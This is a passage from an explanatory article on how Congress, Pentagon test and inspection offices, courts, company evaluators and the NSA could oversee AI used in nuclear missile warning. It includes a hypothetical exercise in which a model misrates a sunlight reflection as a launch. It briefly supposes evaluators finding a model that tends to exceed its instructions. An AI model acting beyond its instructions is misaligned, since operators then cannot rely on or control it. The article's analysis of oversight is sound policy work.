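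Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act addresses misuse by people more directly. It would protect staff who report AI misuse, safety concerns or civil liberties violations, and would give them confidential and anonymous ways to report, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. A technician who saw a forbidden connection in a warning centre could then report it without deciding whether the software had malfunctioned. But very few people may know about such a connection, so an anonymous report could still identify the person who made it.

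The Senate committee's text would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also require targeting records. Together, these could show an investigator whether the model put a building on a target list or an officer added it later. Neither chamber's proposal clearly requires the Pentagon to tell suppliers when it has broken their terms.

### Testing and the office that does it

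The Senate text would also set criteria for testing autonomous weapons and military AI before use, and would require that operators be able to intervene. It would give the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation the main responsibility for testing. This office would have to ensure that the systems work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", the Arms Control Association reports.

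Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because the armed services had been testing their own weapons and had reasons to pass them. Two years later, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, after realistic tests showed that its improvements did not justify its cost. The Army had already spent about $1.8 billion on it. The office had no power to cancel the gun, but its independence made poor results harder to dismiss.

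The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate text gives it more to do. Hegseth had already ordered cuts in 2025 that roughly halved its staff. The new cut was still a proposal in early December because Congress had not passed a full-year budget. A temporary law was holding Pentagon spending at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to Greenberg Traurig. Even if Congress restores the money, the office will have to replace the people it lost.

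Even a well-funded office would find it hard to test a warning model. To be 95 per cent confident that the model raises a false alarm in fewer than one of every 1,000 ambiguous events, testers would need about 3,000 independent test cases with no false alarms (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Collecting that many real events would take about 38 years at NORAD's 1979 rate of 78 possible threats a year. Testers would therefore have to use simulated events, which omit whatever their designers did not think of. Simulations designed before 1983, for example, might have omitted sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which caused a Soviet false alarm that year.

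Strictly speaking, each new version of the model needs a new round of tests. The House text makes this harder by setting a goal of getting new AI systems onto the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. That deadline is reasonable for a writing assistant, since an old model may have security flaws that a new one fixes. It does not apply to software built for a single mission, such as a warning centre's own tool, but an analyst could use the shared platform to summarise reports that end up in a nuclear briefing.

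Another part of the House text could improve nuclear safety more than its drafters perhaps intended. It would require the Pentagon to write rules for AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. Software that ranks missile warnings probably fits this description, although the current directive on autonomous weapons does not cover it. The rules would have to address testing, audit records and ways for operators to override the system. The Pentagon would report to the defence committees twice a year until the end of 2032 on the systems it had reviewed, including any it had restricted or suspended.

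Congress might therefore learn which decision tools exist, information that no supplier could provide. But the Pentagon would have a year to write the rules itself, and it would not have to suspend anything in the meantime.

### Committees, inspectors general and courts

Congressional committees can hear classified evidence, summon officials and refuse funding. By law, the Pentagon must report each year on its special access programmes, which restrict access more tightly than ordinary secrets, and notify the defence committees 30 days before starting one. But the defence secretary can limit details of the most sensitive programmes to each committee's chair and its senior member from the other party. If an AI warning model were part of such a programme, these few lawmakers would have to judge it with little expert help.

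The Pentagon's inspector general has investigators with security clearances and can look into a complaint without waiting for Congress. The office can recommend that the Pentagon stop using a system but cannot order it to stop. The defense secretary can also block an inquiry that touches on operational plans or other sensitive matters, in which case the inspector general must tell Congress. The inspector general also has little job security. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

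The CIA's secret interrogation programme after the attacks of September 2001 shows how such oversight can succeed and fail. In May 2004, the agency's inspector general completed a review that found interrogators had used unauthorised methods, including threatening a prisoner with a power drill. Within weeks, the CIA's director suspended the harshest techniques. This was a success for an internal watchdog, although the agency resumed some of the techniques that summer. The Senate Intelligence Committee did much worse. The CIA had briefed only its leaders, and the other members learned of the techniques only after the programme had been running for four years, on 6 September 2006, the day President Bush revealed it to the public.

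Courts usually need a leak before they can act against secret programs. In 2013, a few months after the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to secret surveillance, Edward Snowden leaked an order that made a telephone company hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was one of those customers, so it could sue, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled the collection illegal. Congress ended it the same year. The remedy came in time because the harm was continuing, but a leak and a two-year lawsuit would come too late to prevent a nuclear launch.

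Congress may soon oversee military AI more actively. Adam Smith, the Democrat in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee in January, wants to revive its subcommittee on oversight and investigations and to examine contracts with private companies. The committee could demand the unpublished terms of the eight classified AI agreements. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would have the director of national intelligence review how intelligence agencies use AI to support targeting.

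### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

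An auditor might catch a company that ignores its own test results, which would help every customer, including the Pentagon. But these commitments concern how a company runs itself, and do not give the auditor access to a warning centre or a say in how the military uses a model. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection, which also supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, have not signed them.

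On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei also proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed his own company to it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Before a company sells a model to the military, these evaluators might discover that it tends to exceed its instructions. But they would work at the company, not at the Pentagon, so they would miss errors caused by military data, a badly designed screen or a rushed crew. A version trained further for classified work might also behave differently from the one they examined.

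Representative Josh Gottheimer doubts that outside testers can replace the government, because they lack the capacity and security clearances. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that he and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. It would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, and generally to follow its recommendations before deploying the models. The review would take 30 days and could be extended by another 30, and a developer could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. Trump's executive order of 2 June, by contrast, makes such testing voluntary.

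This bill would let someone outside the company block a model, which neither the accord nor the offer of evaluators does. But the NSA would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so a model could pass and still be very bad at telling a missile from a reflection. The NSA is also part of the Pentagon, so the reviewer would belong to one of the model's largest customers.

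### A misread warning in an exercise

Suppose a warning centre runs an exercise with recorded satellite data. Its AI model rates a reflection of sunlight as a probable launch. The duty officer checks that rating against the radar data, rejects it and continues the exercise.

No public AI-specific law clearly requires anyone to record this incident. The exercise staff would probably note it, but they might record it as a success for the officer rather than a failure of the model. In a real crisis, with 40 detections and no time to check the radar, the same error could reach the president.

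If the House text became law, the centre would have to report the error, since the exercise was realistic and the mistake could have caused serious harm. A Pentagon official would then decide whether the response should be local, run by the programme responsible for the software, or department-wide. Only a department-wide rating would require a written plan and proof that the fix was in place before the Pentagon kept using the system. The official would need to know which other offices used the same model, because an error that looked local might also affect the intelligence summaries and the planning staff.

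| Who | When they would learn of the error | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The centre's commander | The same day, if the crew reports it | Stop using the model there |
| The Pentagon's incident official, under the House text | "Promptly", with no fixed deadline | Alert other offices, restrict the model or require a fix |
| The supplier | When the Pentagon chooses to tell it | Retrain the model |
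| The operational test office | When someone shares the report | Test again and advise |
| The inspector general | When someone complains | Investigate and recommend |
| The armed services committees | Possibly only in an annual report | Question officials or cut funding |
| A court | Probably never | Nothing without a plaintiff |

If the supplier learned of the error and judged it material, the Banks-Gillibrand bill would give it seven days to report the flaw to the Pentagon. The Pentagon would already know about it, but the report would still be useful if the supplier had found the same flaw in versions that other military offices used.

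The centre's commander could suspend the model fastest but might have the strongest reasons not to. The crew would then have to sort detections by hand, and they might be out of practice, or the centre might no longer have enough staff to do it. The power to suspend a model is therefore of little use unless the centre regularly rehearses working without it. An official in Washington could more easily order a suspension, but would learn of the problem later and know less about what the centre needed at the time.

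Someone also has to fix the faults that are reported. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system misclassified the aircraft as missiles. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot, later wrote that tests had revealed this kind of misclassification before the war but nobody had adequately fixed it.
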